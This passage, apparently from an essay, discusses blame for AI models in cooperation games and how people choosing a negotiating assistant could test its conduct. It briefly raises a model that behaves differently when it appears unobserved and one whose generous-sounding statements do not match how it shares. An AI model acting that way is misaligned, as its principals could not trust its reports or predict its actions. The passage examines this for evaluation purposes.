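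*Blame* depends on what an agent understood and was trying to do, so statements matter more here. Someone who harms a partner deserves correction if they misread the payoff table and reproach if they understood it. Schwitzgebel notes that we can appropriately praise one part of a person's conduct and criticize another. We can admire Juliet's assessment of the evidence and still criticize how she grades. But a model's statements are weak evidence of what it understood, and it isn't obvious that blaming a model makes sense. When an instruction to maximize points leads to a selfish move, whoever wrote the instruction seems mostly responsible. If a developer trained a model to sound generous and never tested how it shares, the developer deserves the criticism.

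People who are choosing a delegate, such as an assistant to negotiate for them, have the most reason to want Schwitzgebel's kind of list. They need to know how the model behaves under the instructions they will give it, including when its actions appear to be unobserved and when cooperating requires a large sacrifice. They may not want the most cooperative model either. A negotiator that gives half of its client's money to the other side is being generous at the client's expense, and a client might prefer one that bargains hard and keeps its promises. A model's stated values could still help them decide what to test, but they should base the final choice on how it plays.
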